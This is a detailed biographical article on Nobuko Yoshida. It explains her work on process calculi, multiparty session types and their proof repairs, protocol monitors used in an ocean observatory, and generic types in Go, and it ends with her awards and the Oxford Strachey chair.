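# Nobuko Yoshida: from session types to Oxford's Christopher Strachey Chair and Safeguarded AI

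## Education in Japan and first research on concurrent programs, to 2002

Nobuko Yoshida is a computer scientist who holds the Christopher Strachey chair at the University of Oxford. She works on concurrency, the study of programs that run at the same time and exchange messages. Her best-known work is the theory of multiparty session types, which she published in 2008 with Kohei Honda and Marco Carbone. The theory provides a way to check that several communicating programs follow an agreed protocol. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, supports part of this research through its Safeguarded AI programme. Several of the underlying ideas took shape at Keio University in Japan in the early 1990s.

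Yoshida took a bachelor's degree in electronic engineering at Keio in 1992, as Pallister notes in *Maths and Computing Awardee 2020*, and a master's degree there in 1994. She then worked for a doctorate jointly at Keio and the University of Manchester. Her supervisors were Mario Tokoro and Cliff Jones, a former student of Tony Hoare, according to the University of Oxford's *Welcome to our new Strachey Chair, Professor Nobuko Yoshida*. Keio granted the doctorate on 21 September 1996.

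Imperial College London's *Professor Nobuko Yoshida* lists the posts that followed: a fellowship of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a research fellowship at the University of Sussex, a lectureship at the University of Leicester, and from 2002 a lectureship at Imperial. Yoshida also had some connection to the University of Edinburgh, which she gave as her address on a 1996 research report.

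### Processes that exchange messages

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing laid the foundations of the theory of computation in the 1930s. Their theory suits a single machine that takes in data, processes it and returns an answer. *The Kohei Honda Prize for Distributed Systems*, from Yoshida's Mobility Reading Group, explains that it doesn't really account for a computation spread over many places. Two servers communicating over a network may never produce a final answer. Their behaviour can depend on whose message arrives first, and each server changes state as they exchange messages.

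A process calculus is a small formal language for describing such programs. The important one here is the π-calculus, which Milner, Parrow and Walker (1992) presented in *A Calculus of Mobile Processes, I*. Its processes communicate over named channels and can send channel names as messages, so the connections between them can change while the system runs.

Write `a!v.Q` for a process that sends `v` on channel `a` and then continues as `Q`. Write `a?(x).P` for a process that waits on `a`, receives something, and continues as `P` with the received thing in place of `x`. A vertical bar means "running side by side". One step of communication is then:

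`a!v.Q | a?(x).P  →  Q | P[v/x]`

where `P[v/x]` is `P` with `v` substituted for `x`. Now suppose the thing sent is `p`, the channel that leads to a printer:

`a!p.Q | a?(x).x!doc  →  Q | p!doc`

After the step, the process on the right can reach the printer, which it could not do before, and is about to send a document there.

The sender in this calculus can't get to `Q` until a receiver is ready. That is a handshake, and messages on a real network don't travel by handshake. In 1991 Kohei Honda, then a master's student at Keio, and Tokoro proposed a version without it. In Honda and Tokoro's *An object calculus for asynchronous communication* nothing may come after a send:

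`a!v | a?(x).P  →  P[v/x]`

The message stays in the system until a process receives it. If the sender has more to do, it runs the remaining work `Q` in parallel with the message, written `a!v | Q`, and `Q` may run for some time before `v` arrives. If the sender needs confirmation that `v` arrived, the programmer has to make it wait for an acknowledgement on another channel.

Honda and Tokoro described their calculus as a reduction of Milner's with the same expressive power, but it lacks the full π-calculus's mixed choice operator, which lets a process offer either to send on one channel or to receive on another and then commit to whichever becomes possible. Catuscia Palamidessi later proved that no version of the calculus without mixed choice can encode it. The asynchronous calculus can still express most other features, including handshakes and messages that carry several names at once.

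### When two processes count as the same

Anyone replacing one program with another, such as a slow server with a fast one, needs to know when two processes are equal. Comparing their answers isn't enough, because a process may never produce one. The usual test is bisimilarity, which treats two processes as equal if an observer interacting with them never sees one make a move that the other cannot match.

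Whether an observer can tell two processes apart depends on what the observer can see. Suppose one process picks up any message on `a` and puts an identical one straight back, forever, while another does nothing. An observer who notices the message being taken can tell them apart, but one who only sends messages into the network and looks at what comes out cannot. Both kinds of observer are reasonable, and Honda and Yoshida argued in *On Reduction-Based Process Semantics* (conference version 1993, journal version 1995) that the observational method gives no way to choose between them.

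So they dropped the observer and kept only the steps that processes take, shown by the arrows above. They started with two requirements for any notion of equality. It must still hold when both processes go into the same larger program, and it must be "reduction-closed", meaning that if P = Q and P can reach some state P′, then Q can reach some state Q′ with P′ = Q′.

This is too weak, as a counterexample shows. Let G be a message on a private channel where no process will ever listen, so that G is inert. Now declare that "P alongside G" equals "Q alongside G" for every P and Q. This theory is absurd, but it is reduction-closed, and it is consistent because it doesn't equate everything with everything. Honda and Yoshida therefore also required all processes that can never interact with their surroundings to be equal to each other. G then equals the empty process, so it drops out of both sides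 of the equation and every P equals every Q. That makes the theory inconsistent, which rules it out.

The equalities this construction produces coincide in many cases with the observational ones, which is good evidence that it captures the right notion. Yoshida evidently continued this line of work in her doctorate, since the first chapter of her thesis, *A study of behavioural semantics for concurrent calculi* (1996), has a section on the significance of reduction-based semantics.

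Another early joint paper, "Combinatory Representation of Mobile Processes" (1994), asked how few building blocks the asynchronous calculus needs. Logicians had long known that two fixed operations, S and K, can replace all the variables of the λ-calculus, Church's language of functions. In the π-calculus the awkward construct is input, because `a?(x).P` lets a received name land anywhere inside an arbitrary `P`. Honda and Yoshida replaced it with a handful of atoms, each with a fixed reaction to a message. Yoshida set them out again in *Minimality and Separation Results on Asynchronous Mobile Processes*, a report from her time at Sussex:

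| Atom | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| message m(a,v) | carries the name v to channel a |
| duplicator d(a,b,c) | sends whatever arrives at a to both b and c |
| forwarder fw(a,b) | passes on to b whatever arrives at a |
| killer k(a) | swallows whatever arrives at a |
| right binder br(a,b) | receives a name e at a, then becomes a forwarder from b to e |
| left binder bl(a,b) | receives a name e at a, then becomes a forwarder from e to b |
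| synchroniser s(a,b,c) | receives anything at a, then becomes a forwarder from b to c |

The translation works through the body of an input piece by piece. If the body does nothing, the input becomes a killer. If it only sends the received name on to `b`, the input becomes a forwarder. If the body consists of two processes side by side, the translation puts a duplicator in front and then handles each half separately in the same way. Yoshida proved that every process is bisimilar to its translation.

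She also showed that five atoms are enough. For example, a duplicator can replace a forwarder by sending its second copy to a private channel that no process reads, and a binder can similarly replace the killer. The report's main theorem is that removing any of the remaining five (message, duplicator, the two binders and the synchroniser) makes some process inexpressible. Benjamin Pierce, Davide Sangiorgi and Vasco Vasconcelos had independently asked whether all five were necessary.

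The count of five excludes parallel composition, private channels and unlimited copying of processes, which Yoshida took as given. Without copying, the best result she cited needed up to 19 atoms. Private channels also bind names, so some binding remained for others to remove. Meredith and Stay (2017), in *Name-free combinators for concurrency*, credited Yoshida with eliminating the bound names that come from input and took her combinators as their starting point.

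### Types for conversations

It is easy to show that the π-calculus can imitate other kinds of computation. For much of the following decade, Honda and Yoshida worked on the harder problem of restricting communication so tightly that a process can do only what the imitated system could do. The natural tool for this is a type system, a set of rules that accepts some programs and rejects others before they run.

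Yoshida's first type system of this kind is in *Graph Types for Monadic Mobile Processes*, the report with the Edinburgh address. If each message can carry only one name, a process must send a pair of names in two consecutive messages. Existing type systems could not describe this sequence, a problem Milner had left open. Graph types include the order of actions in the type. Yoshida used them to prove that two typed processes exchanging many-name messages are equal exactly when their one-name-at-a-time encodings are equal.

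At Sussex she worked with Matthew Hennessy on code that moves between machines. Yoshida and Hennessy's *Assigning Types to Processes* gives different types to different pieces of incoming code, so that the receiving machine can limit what each piece may do. She wrote several more papers with Honda, including an analysis of ordinary function calls in terms of games (1997) and two papers on preventing leaks of secret information (2000 and 2002).

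Session types came out of the same circle, but the two-party theory is Honda's rather than Yoshida's. He published "Types for Dyadic Interaction" in 1993 and a first programming language on those lines with Kaku Takeuchi and Makoto Kubo in 1994. Later researchers built on the version that Honda, Vasconcelos and Kubo published in 1998 in *Language Primitives and Type Discipline for Structured Communication-Based Programming*. They thanked Yoshida for discussions and for criticism of an earlier draft. They also discussed graph types as a rare precedent for putting sequence into types. Graph types, they wrote, guarantee a much stronger property than their own system does, but may make it harder for a computer to work out the types. Yoshida described her part to Pallister as having "generalised the original session types theory with my collaborators".

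Honda (1959–2012) received his master's degree from Keio in 1991 and his doctorate there in 1994, and moved to Europe in 1995. He worked at Manchester, Edinburgh and then Queen Mary University of London, where he became a reader in 2002. He was a theorist who also worked a good deal with engineers. He advised on standards for web services and financial messages, and started Scribble, a language for writing down protocols. After he died on 4 December 2012, the European Joint Conferences on Theory and Practice of Software (ETAPS) gave him the first ETAPS Award. The tribute, which the Mobility Reading Group reproduces in *In memory of Kohei Honda*, credits the 1998 paper with starting an entire research area.

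A session, in that paper, is a conversation between two parties on a channel of its own. A session type describes the order and kind of messages that one party may send and receive on that channel. Take a client that wants to know whether a number is prime. With `!` for sending and `?` for receiving, its type is:

`!int; ?bool; end`

The client sends an integer, receives a Boolean (true or false), and stops. The server needs the opposite type, which swaps every send with a receive:

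`?int; !bool; end`

After the client sends 7, its remaining type is `?bool; end` and the server's is `!bool; end`, which are again opposites. The server replies "true" and the session ends. The safety proof relies on opposite types staying opposite after every step. Honda and colleagues proved that a program that passes the type check never reaches a communication error. They defined an error as a state in which two processes' next actions on a session channel don't match, for instance because both are sends, or in which three or more processes try to use the channel at once.

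The channel in the example carries an integer and then a Boolean. Most type systems for the π-calculus would have rejected this example because they permanently fixed one kind of content per channel.

Besides a simple question and answer, the types can describe conversations that loop, or in which one party offers a menu of options and the other picks one. A party can also hand its end of a conversation to a third party. In the paper's file-server example, the main server accepts a connection and passes it to an idle worker, and the client continues as before.

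What the theorem does not exclude is deadlock, a state in which no participant can proceed although some have not finished. Suppose two processes share two sessions, `k` and `h`:

`k?(x).h!1  |  h?(y).k!2`

The left process sends on `h` only after it receives an integer on `k`, and the right process sends on `k` only after it receives an integer on `h`, so both wait forever. The program still passes the type check, because the check compares the two ends of one session at a time and the ends of each session match. On `k`, the left process has type `?int; end` and the right has `!int; end`, and on `h` the types are swapped. The deadlock arises from how the two sessions interleave, which the check does not examine.

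The same limitation matters as soon as a protocol has a third participant. Honda and colleagues' main worked example is a cash machine that talks to a customer in one session and to the bank in another. In the first, the machine receives an amount and then chooses between "dispense" and "overdraft". In the second, it sends the amount and receives "success" or "failure". Each session has its own type, and neither type refers to the other, so a machine that handed over the cash before checking with the bank would satisfy both. To forbid that, a type has to describe all three participants together. Honda, Yoshida and Carbone set out to provide such types in 2008.

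## Multiparty session types: the 2008 theory and its later revision

*Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types* (Honda, Yoshida and Carbone, 2008) extended session types from two participants to any number. The paper appeared at POPL, a leading conference on programming languages, which gave it an award in 2018. A longer version followed in the Journal of the ACM (Honda, Yoshida and Carbone, 2016). The need for this extension arose in a World Wide Web Consortium working group that was designing a language for business protocols. The three researchers were invited experts to the group, and its members kept asking for a theory that covered more than two parties.

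In their main example, two buyers want to share the cost of an expensive book. Buyer 1 sends the seller a title, and the seller quotes both buyers a price, say 60. Buyer 1 then tells Buyer 2 how much it will pay, say 40. Buyer 2 either agrees to pay the other 20 and sends an address, in which case the seller replies with a delivery date, or quits.

### Why three two-party types are not enough

Three separate two-party sessions could carry these messages. Buyer 1 would have the type `!string; ?int; end` towards the seller and `!int; end` towards Buyer 2. Buyer 2's type towards the seller would be:

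`?int; ⊕{ok: !string; ?date; end, quit: end}`

Here `⊕` marks a choice that the participant makes itself, and the seller's matching type has `&` in the same place because the other side makes that choice.

Suppose a programmer writes a seller that sends the quote to Buyer 2, waits for a decision, and only then sends the quote to Buyer 1. The program passes all the two-party checks because the messages within each session come in the right order. When it runs, however, it reaches a deadlock that no pair of types shows: the seller waits for Buyer 2's decision, Buyer 2 waits for Buyer 1's offer, and Buyer 1 waits for the seller's quote.

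The two-party theory also relies on the two sides having opposite types, so that either type describes the whole conversation. This fails with a third participant because Buyer 1's types don't describe what Buyer 2 and the seller send each other.

### One type for the whole protocol

Honda, Yoshida and Carbone therefore started from a description of the whole protocol as seen from outside, which they called a global type. With `B1`, `B2` and `S` for the participants, the two-buyer protocol is:

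```
B1 → S  : string          title
S  → B1 : int             quote (60)
S  → B2 : int             quote (60)
B1 → B2 : int             offer (40)
B2 → S  : { ok:   B2 → S : string     address
                  S → B2 : date
                  end,
            quit: end }
```

A computer then derives each participant's part, its local type, by an operation called projection. It goes through the global type from the top. A line in which the participant sends becomes a send, a line in which it receives becomes a receive, and it skips lines that don't involve the participant. The results are:

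| Participant | Local type |
|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | `S!string; S?int; B2!int; end` |
| Buyer 2 | `S?int; B1?int; S⊕{ok: S!string; S?date; end, quit: end}` |
| Seller | `B1?string; B1!int; B2!int; B2&{ok: B2?string; B2!date; end, quit: end}` |

Choices need one more rule. Buyer 1 doesn't see whether Buyer 2 accepts or quits, so its behaviour afterwards cannot depend on that. The 2008 rule, now known as plain merging, requires a participant outside the choice to have the same local type in every branch. Buyer 1 has `end` in both branches, so the projection succeeds.

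Each programmer can now check one program against one local type without seeing the others. The faulty seller behaves like this:

`B1?string; B2!int; B2&{ok: B2?string; B2!date; B1!int; end, quit: B1!int; end}`

The check rejects it because the seller's local type requires sending Buyer 1 the quote before waiting for Buyer 2's decision. The check also rejects a Buyer 2 program that accepts before receiving Buyer 1's offer, which the two-party types would have allowed.

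Global types in the 2008 paper also name the channel that carries each message, which makes another fault possible. Messages are asynchronous and wait in queues. The seller's quote and Buyer 1's offer come from different senders, so they can reach Buyer 2 in either order. If both used the same channel, Buyer 2 might take 40 for the price and 60 for the offer, and calculate its own share as −20. Checking the data types would not catch this, because both messages are integers. The paper gives Buyer 2 two receiving channels and adds an analysis of the order of events in the global type that detects the mistake. Bettini and colleagues later simplified the theory by dropping the channels and identifying messages by sender and receiver, as the local types above do. Most later work uses that style.

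### What the check guarantees

If every program passes the check against its own projection of the same global type, then no participant receives a kind of message it can't handle, the messages follow the order in the global type, and the session makes progress, meaning it doesn't deadlock.

These results assume that the network loses no messages and delivers messages from one sender on one channel in order. Progress is guaranteed only within a single session, so a program that takes part in two sessions at once can still deadlock, as in the two-party theory.

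The theory does not check whether the protocol is sensible. It would accept a global type in which Buyer 2 must send its address before it receives a price. It would also accept a Buyer 1 that offers −40, since the type requires only an integer, and a Buyer 2 that always quits.

Projection rejects protocols that the participants cannot carry out with the information they have. Suppose the designer also requires Buyer 1 to finish by sending Buyer 2 "thanks" after an acceptance and "sorry" after a refusal. Buyer 1 receives no message indicating which happened, so it has no valid local type and the designer has to change the protocol.

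The classical theory also excludes some reasonable protocols. A designer might want the seller to withdraw the quote if Buyer 2 takes too long. The seller could then withdraw the quote at the same moment that Buyer 2 accepts it, which the classical theory rules out by letting only one participant make each choice. Bocchi, Hu and colleagues (2026) added choices of this kind in *Mixed Choice in Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types*. In their system, one designated participant decides which branch counts, and the software discards messages that the decision makes obsolete.

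### The gap in the later proofs

Plain merging turned out to be too strict. Suppose the seller tells Buyer 1 how the purchase ended, and Buyer 1 then pays Buyer 2 the promised 40. Leaving out the address and the date, the last part of the protocol becomes:

```
B2 → S : { ok:   S → B1 : sold;       B1 → B2 : int; end,
           quit: S → B1 : cancelled;  end }
```

Buyer 1 now has different local types in the two branches, so plain merging refuses the protocol. Yet nothing is wrong with it. Buyer 1 only has to listen for both messages and act on the one that comes:

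`S&{sold: B2!int; end, cancelled: end}`

Yoshida and colleagues introduced a more generous rule, full merging, that combines the branches in this way. Other theorists and several tools adopted it.

In *Less Is More* (2019), Alceste Scalas and Yoshida found that published safety proofs for full merging didn't work. *Less is More Revisited* (2024), by Hou, Yoshida and Kuhn, explains the fault in detail. A safety proof shows that a program that passes the check still passes after every step. Because the local types change as participants exchange messages, the proof needs a property of the whole set of local types that holds at the start and still holds after each step.

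The faulty proofs used a property called consistency. Two participants' local types are consistent if deleting everything that concerns anyone else leaves two opposite types, as in a two-party session. Plain merging always produces consistent types, but full merging doesn't always. In the amended protocol, Buyer 2's type is `S⊕{ok: B1?int; end, quit: end}`. Comparing it with Buyer 1's type means deleting the choice Buyer 2 sends to the seller. The `ok` branch then leaves "receive an integer from Buyer 1" and the `quit` branch leaves nothing. These can't be combined into one type, so the test fails. The protocol still works because the seller tells Buyer 1 whether to pay, but comparing only two participants at a time leaves that message out.

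Hou and colleagues list five works with this flaw, including the one in which Yoshida and colleagues introduced full merging. Two of the five explicitly claimed that full merging gives consistent types. The 2008 and 2016 papers are not on the list because they use plain merging and their proofs are correct. The theorem that the flawed proofs were meant to establish is true, although nobody had a valid general proof of it in 2019.

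### Checking the local types directly

Scalas and Yoshida responded by doing without the global type. In their bottom-up method, the programmer writes the local types or a computer infers them from the programs, whereas the top-down method projects them from a global type. A model checker, a tool that explores all the states a system can reach, then examines the local types together. They must at least be safe, meaning that whenever one participant is ready to send to another that is ready to receive from it, the receiver can accept that message, and this remains true after every step.

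If each message passes by handshake, the amended protocol has only five states from Buyer 2's decision onwards, so the check is quick. The user can also choose which further properties to test, such as freedom from deadlock. However, Pischke and Yoshida (2026) note in *Sound and Complete Characterisations of Liveness by Multiparty Global Protocols* that the check is PSPACE-complete for handshake communication, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. If messages wait in queues of unlimited length, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case.

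Some researchers read too much into the 2019 paper and concluded that global types themselves were unsound. Their conclusion was hard to refute until someone had a correct proof for full merging.

### Repairing the top-down proof

Yoshida and Ping Hou gave such a proof in 2024, and Iona Kuhn joined them for the extended version. They replaced consistency with a relation called association, which Yoshida, Hou and others had first developed for protocols whose participants can crash. A set of local types is associated with a global type if each participant's type is a subtype of its projection. A subtype can safely replace another type because it permits receiving at least the same messages and sending at most the same ones.

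The amended protocol shows why the proof needs association rather than exact projection. After Buyer 2 accepts, only the "sold" branch of the global type remains, and its projection onto Buyer 1 is `S&{sold: B2!int; end}`. Buyer 1's actual type still includes "cancelled", because Buyer 1 has received nothing yet. The two types are no longer equal, so exact projection fails. Association still holds, because it is harmless for a participant to be ready to receive a message that is never sent.

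Hou and colleagues proved that every step of the local types associated with a global type matches a step of the global type. Conversely, if the global type allows two participants to communicate, the local types do too, though perhaps with a different message from the same set of options. The safety theorem for full merging follows. For deadlock-freedom and liveness, they also assume a single session with exactly one program for each participant. These results are for synchronous communication, whereas the 2008 theory was asynchronous.

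They also corrected a mistake in *Less Is More* itself. Its definition of a live program was so loose that a program sending the number 5 to a participant that doesn't exist would count as live.

*What is a Good Projection?* (Masters and Yoshida, 2026) addressed the underlying problem that every new variant of projection needed its own safety proof. It gave general conditions that guarantee a projection is correct, with or without queues. Eight projections from the literature meet these conditions, including the 2008 one, but four others are incorrect. The errors in these four are worse than the 2019 finding because the safety theorem itself is false. A program can pass the check and then step into a state that fails it.

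### Liveness, and where the theory stands in 2026

A session can be free of deadlock and still leave one participant waiting forever. Suppose Buyer 1 may ask the seller for a new quote as often as it likes, and the seller contacts Buyer 2 only when Buyer 1 is done:

`G = B1 → S : { again: G, done: S → B2 : int; end }`

If Buyer 1 always chooses "again", communication continues without deadlock, but Buyer 2 never receives a message. The protocol therefore lacks liveness, the property that every participant waiting to communicate can eventually do so.

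*Formally Verified Liveness with Multiparty Session Types in Rocq* (Keskin, Yoshida and van Glabbeek, 2026) gives the first computer-checked proof of liveness for multiparty session types. The proof takes about 14,000 lines in Rocq, a program that verifies every step of a proof. It shows that a session is live if its programs pass the check against local types associated with a balanced global type. A global type is balanced if every participant still due to take part appears within a bounded number of steps, whatever the others choose. The haggling protocol is not balanced because Buyer 1 can postpone Buyer 2's turn without limit.

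The proof counts the communications that can come before a waiting participant's next turn. Balance makes that number finite. The proof also assumes fairness, which means that two participants who are able to communicate eventually do. Under fairness, the number keeps falling until the participant and its partner are ready for each other, and then their communication must take place.

The computer-checked proof covers only synchronous communication and plain merging. It doesn't cover full merging, the rule that caused the trouble in 2019, for which there are only proofs on paper. Keskin and colleagues expect their proof to extend to full merging because no step depends on how merging works, but the earlier Rocq proofs they built on would have to be extended first.

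The paper presenting the Rocq proof still described the bottom-up method as generally able to accept more programs than the top-down one. This was the common view, but in July 2026 Pischke and Yoshida proved it wrong for live sessions. They showed that a session passes the bottom-up check and is live exactly when it passes the top-down check for some balanced global type. The result requires the most permissive subtyping that is still safe, and a version of full merging that is the most expressive of the four projections they considered but also takes the most computation.

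Their proof reconstructs a global type from any set of safe and live local types. The procedure runs the local types, gives each pair of participants a regular turn, and records every communication. It follows all branches of a choice and adds a loop when it returns to an earlier state. For the three local types in the table above, it produces the original two-buyer protocol because only one pair can communicate at each step.

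The choice between the methods is then a practical one. A global type takes effort to write, but people can read it, and in Pischke and Yoshida's tests the top-down check was often faster than an existing bottom-up model checker. Their equivalence result applies to single sessions with handshake communication in which participants exchange only ordinary data. It doesn't extend to sessions in which participants also send each other channels. Hou and colleagues give an example in which one participant sends another a channel whose type refers back to itself. The example's local types are safe and live, but no global type in their system is associated with them.

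## Imperial College, software in use, awards and the Oxford chair, 2002 to 2024

Yoshida did most of her work on multiparty session types at Imperial College London, where she started as a lecturer in 2002. An old Imperial biography lists her next posts as reader (the grade below professor) and Advanced Fellow of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a UK public funding body. She became a professor in 2012, according to Pallister. The University of Oxford's *Nobuko Yoshida* lists an EPSRC Established Career Fellowship starting in April 2020.

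Her main collaborators in these years, apart from Honda, were younger researchers who turned the theory into tools. Raymond Hu worked with her on protocols in Java, Rumyana Neykova on monitoring, Nicholas Ng on parallel programs, Alceste Scalas on the language Scala, and Julien Lange and Bernardo Toninho on checking Go programs. Many of their joint papers came out of an EPSRC programme that ran from May 2013 to May 2020. The University of Edinburgh's *A Basis for Concurrency and Distribution* documents the programme. The programme's advisory board included people from Red Hat, Cognizant and Amazon.

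### From web services to Scribble

The World Wide Web Consortium group that prompted the 2008 theory was designing a "choreography" language, which would let a business describe an exchange between several web services from an outside observer's viewpoint. Honda and Yoshida began translating this language into the π-calculus in 2003 so that session types could rule out deadlocks. Robin Milner also took part, according to Red Hat, the software company that later supported the work.

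The translation took more than five years because the language was so elaborate. As Yoshida, Hu and colleagues recall in *The Scribble Protocol Language*, even a protocol that sends a single greeting needed definitions of participants, roles, relationships, channels, kinds of information and tokens before the designer could describe the message. Honda proposed a much simpler notation, called Scribble. The guide from JBoss, Red Hat's open-source community, gives the greeting in full:

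```
protocol HelloWorld (role You) {
    You introduces World;
    Hello from You to World;
}
```

Honda began the first draft in Paris in December 2006, during a sabbatical. It was seventy pages long, with 29 examples, many of them from his contacts in financial computing. He emailed it to colleagues in industry, and two members of the choreography group, Gary Brown and Steve Ross-Talbot, began implementing it.

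Scribble came before the theory that now underlies it. Honda, Yoshida and Carbone arrived at multiparty session types by working out the essence of Scribble in the π-calculus. The first version of the language therefore had an incomplete theoretical basis, which caused practical difficulties for the tools, according to Red Hat's *Introduction to Savara* (2014). For the second version, the developers tried to include only constructs that the theory could justify.

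Imperial College London wrote in 2018 that Yoshida established the Red Hat Scribble project. A more detailed history, which Yoshida wrote with Hu, Neykova and Ng, credits Honda with starting Scribble and Red Hat with opening the project.

Scribble reached commercial users through Savara, a set of tools that Red Hat and the consultancy Cognizant started in 2009 for testing a system's design against the original business requirements. Savara translates business diagrams into Scribble and then projects them onto the individual services. By 2013 a Cognizant business unit was using it commercially.

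Red Hat reported that an insurance company tackled the same problem with and without the method, and that the method cut the time for gathering requirements and defining the architecture by 80%. It also reported that a tool that included Savara took two minutes to trace a defect at a bank that had occupied three teams of five people for 47 hours. These figures come from the project's own presentation and don't isolate the effect of Scribble. The first version of Savara relied mainly on older tools for the choreography language and used Scribble only for experiments.

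### Monitors in the ocean observatory

The best-documented use of Scribble is in the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a US project that collects data from instruments at sea for researchers. Different organisations own parts of the system, so its operators needed a way to enforce rules on programs they had not written. Yoshida's group supplied monitors, which check messages while the programs run.

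Hu, Neykova and colleagues, in *Practical interruptible conversations*, describe one of the observatory's protocols. A user asks a controller for access to a sensor for a limited time, and an agent program sends the sensor's readings:

```
User → Controller  : req(60)     request 60 minutes
Controller → Agent : start
Agent → User       : data        repeated
```

The user can pause the readings and resume them later, or stop the session early, and the controller can end the session with a timeout. The 2008 theory rules out such interruptions, so Hu and colleagues added them to Scribble, more than a decade before the 2026 paper on mixed choice.

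Projection gives each participant a local type as before. The monitor turns the local type into a state machine, a table of which messages may come next. For the user, it amounts to this:

| State | Permitted message | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | send `req` to Controller | Streaming |
| Streaming | receive `data` from Agent | Streaming |
| Streaming | send `pause` to Agent | Paused |
| Paused | send `resume` to Agent | Streaming |
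| Streaming or Paused | send `stop` to Agent and Controller | Finished |
| Streaming or Paused | receive `timeout` from Controller | Finished |

The monitor receives the local type, or a reference to it, in the invitation that opens the session. From then on, every message to or from the user's program passes through the monitor. Each message carries a session number, a sender, a receiver, a label such as `data`, and its contents. The monitor uses the session number to find the right table and looks in the current state for a row with that label, sender and receiver. If it finds one, it lets the message through and moves to the next state. It can also check the contents, for example, that a request is for no more than 60 minutes.

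If a faulty program sends `resume` while the readings are still coming in, the monitor blocks the message before it reaches the agent, because the Streaming state has no row for it. The monitor also protects the program from the other participants. For example, it blocks data that a faulty agent sends before the user has asked for any.

The agent may send another reading before it receives the user's pause message. The software that runs the session discards such late readings without treating them as errors. If the user needs every reading, the designer can have `resume` include the number of the last one received, so that the agent can continue from there.

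A type check examines the source code before the program runs and covers everything the program could do, whereas a monitor checks only the messages of the current run. With a monitor alone, a mistake in a rarely used part of the program can go unnoticed for years, until the program sends the wrong message. A monitor also can't make a program send a message that is due, so if one participant stops halfway, the others may wait forever.

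The observatory still had good reasons to use monitors. Its software was written in Python, which lacks the control over channels that a static session check needs. The source code of third-party components may not be available for checking. Monitors can also enforce rules about values that are hard to check statically. In the two-buyer protocol, a monitor could reject the offer of −40.

By 2013 the monitors were part of a release of the observatory's software. Hu and colleagues kept the existing commands for calling a remote service but replaced the code that carried them out, so the monitors checked every call without changes to the applications. Most of the traffic therefore consisted of simple requests and replies. More complex protocols, such as negotiation between agents, were still to come.

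The monitors added little running time. Ten remote calls took 0.103 seconds with the original library, 0.108 with the new one and 0.122 with monitoring switched on. Hu and colleagues report an overhead of 13% relative to the new library without monitoring. Relative to the original library, it is 18%. Most of the extra time went into building the state machine at the start, so long sessions hardly slowed down. One with 1,000 steps took 80.31 seconds without monitoring and 80.53 with it.

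The monitors may not have stayed in use for long. In 2014 the observatory began moving its computing from the University of California San Diego to Rutgers University and adopted a different software system, uFrame (Rutgers slides, 2014), which it was still using in 2017 (Ocean Observatories Initiative, *OOI Cyber-Infrastructure*, 2017). The evidence for the monitors dates from before this change, while the observatory was under construction. The observatory did deploy them, as the University of Oxford says, but there is no good evidence that they were running after the observatory became fully operational in 2016.

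### Generic types in Go

Yoshida's work with Google concerned a different kind of type, the generic type, which lets a programmer write a piece of code once and use it for many kinds of data. Go, the programming language Google introduced in 2009, originally had no generic types. A programmer who wanted lists of integers and lists of strings had to write the list code twice, or allow elements of any type and check them while the program ran. A failed check could crash the program.

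Rob Pike of the Go team asked for help with the design from Philip Wadler, a type theorist at Edinburgh who had worked on generic types for Java. The result was Griesemer, Hu and colleagues (2020), *Featherweight Go*. Wadler and Yoshida wrote it with Robert Griesemer and Ian Lance Taylor of Google and four other academics, including three of Yoshida's regular collaborators, Hu, Lange and Toninho.

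They defined a tiny version of Go, added generic types, and proved the type system sound. They also defined a translation back into the version without generics, which makes a separate copy of the code for each type the program uses. A generic list used for integers and Booleans becomes two ordinary list types. The translated program is equal to the original under bisimilarity, the notion of equality that Yoshida had studied in the 1990s. The paper also gives a way to detect programs that would need infinitely many copies.

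Griesemer and colleagues say their work led the Go team to change how generic code states what it requires of a type, for example that its values can be compared. The team's 2019 draft introduced a new construct for this, called a contract. The 2020 draft instead used interfaces, which Go already had.

The Go team's account is more qualified. In a 2020 episode of the podcast Go Time, Taylor said the simplification was "almost entirely due to Robert" Griesemer, but that the academics had also pushed the team towards interfaces. Griesemer said the two groups had worked out many details independently and that the proofs gave the team confidence in its design.

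The paper also proposed a more flexible rule that lets a generic type have a method only when its contents support it. For example, a pair could be tested for equality only if both of its parts could. In 2020 the Go team had not included this rule in its design but was considering it for later.

Go added generic types in version 1.18, released in 2022. The University of Oxford states that Yoshida's work contributed to their design, and the Go team's comments support this. The project is not evidence that Go adopted session types, because its miniature language has no channels or concurrent processes.

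### Awards and mentoring

Yoshida's most important award is the Most Influential POPL Paper Award, which the 2008 paper received on 10 January 2018. Each year a committee gives the award to a paper from the conference held ten years earlier, based on its influence over the decade, and the authors share $1,000. The citation in SIGPLAN's *Most Influential POPL Paper Award* identifies global types as the central idea and credits the paper with inspiring tools and influencing run-time verification, software contracts and hardware specifications. Carbone accepted the award on behalf of all three authors.

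Yoshida received the Suffrage Science award for mathematics and computing in November 2020. Ursula Martin of Oxford nominated her for her research and her mentoring, especially of women and Japanese researchers. Martin illustrated the research with the example of household software that should turn on the lights when someone reaches the front door but sets the burglar alarm instead.

Yoshida told Pallister that women in research face more difficult periods than men, which keep their careers from progressing smoothly. She thought the situation in the UK had improved over the years, compared with her time as an undergraduate in Japan. Her advice was "You just should not give up." She has supervised several women as doctoral students, and she helped organise the Programming Languages Mentoring Workshop in 2019 and 2020. The University of Oxford counts 19 postdoctoral researchers who went on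 from her group to permanent posts in the UK, the rest of Europe and the US.

She is also a fellow of the British Computer Society, a senior grade of professional membership. Oxford lists an honorary fellowship at the University of Glasgow, which gives her title as Honorary Senior Research Fellow in its School of Computing Science, so this is a research affiliation.

The Mobility Reading Group, which Yoshida leads, lists four more awards for papers:

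| Year | Conference | Subject of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Compiler Construction | turning ordinary functions into parallel code with session types |
| 2023 | Coordination | returning a session to an earlier state after a failure |
| 2023 | ECOOP | protocols whose participants can crash |
| 2024 | PPDP | exactly when one session type can safely replace another |

The 2024 award came ten years after the paper first appeared. As of July 2026 the group listed no awards for 2025 or 2026.

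### The Strachey Chair

Oxford advertised the Christopher Strachey Professorship of Computing in November 2021, and Yoshida took it up on 1 October 2022. It is the oldest chair in the Department of Computer Science and is named after the man who founded Oxford's Programming Research Group in 1965.

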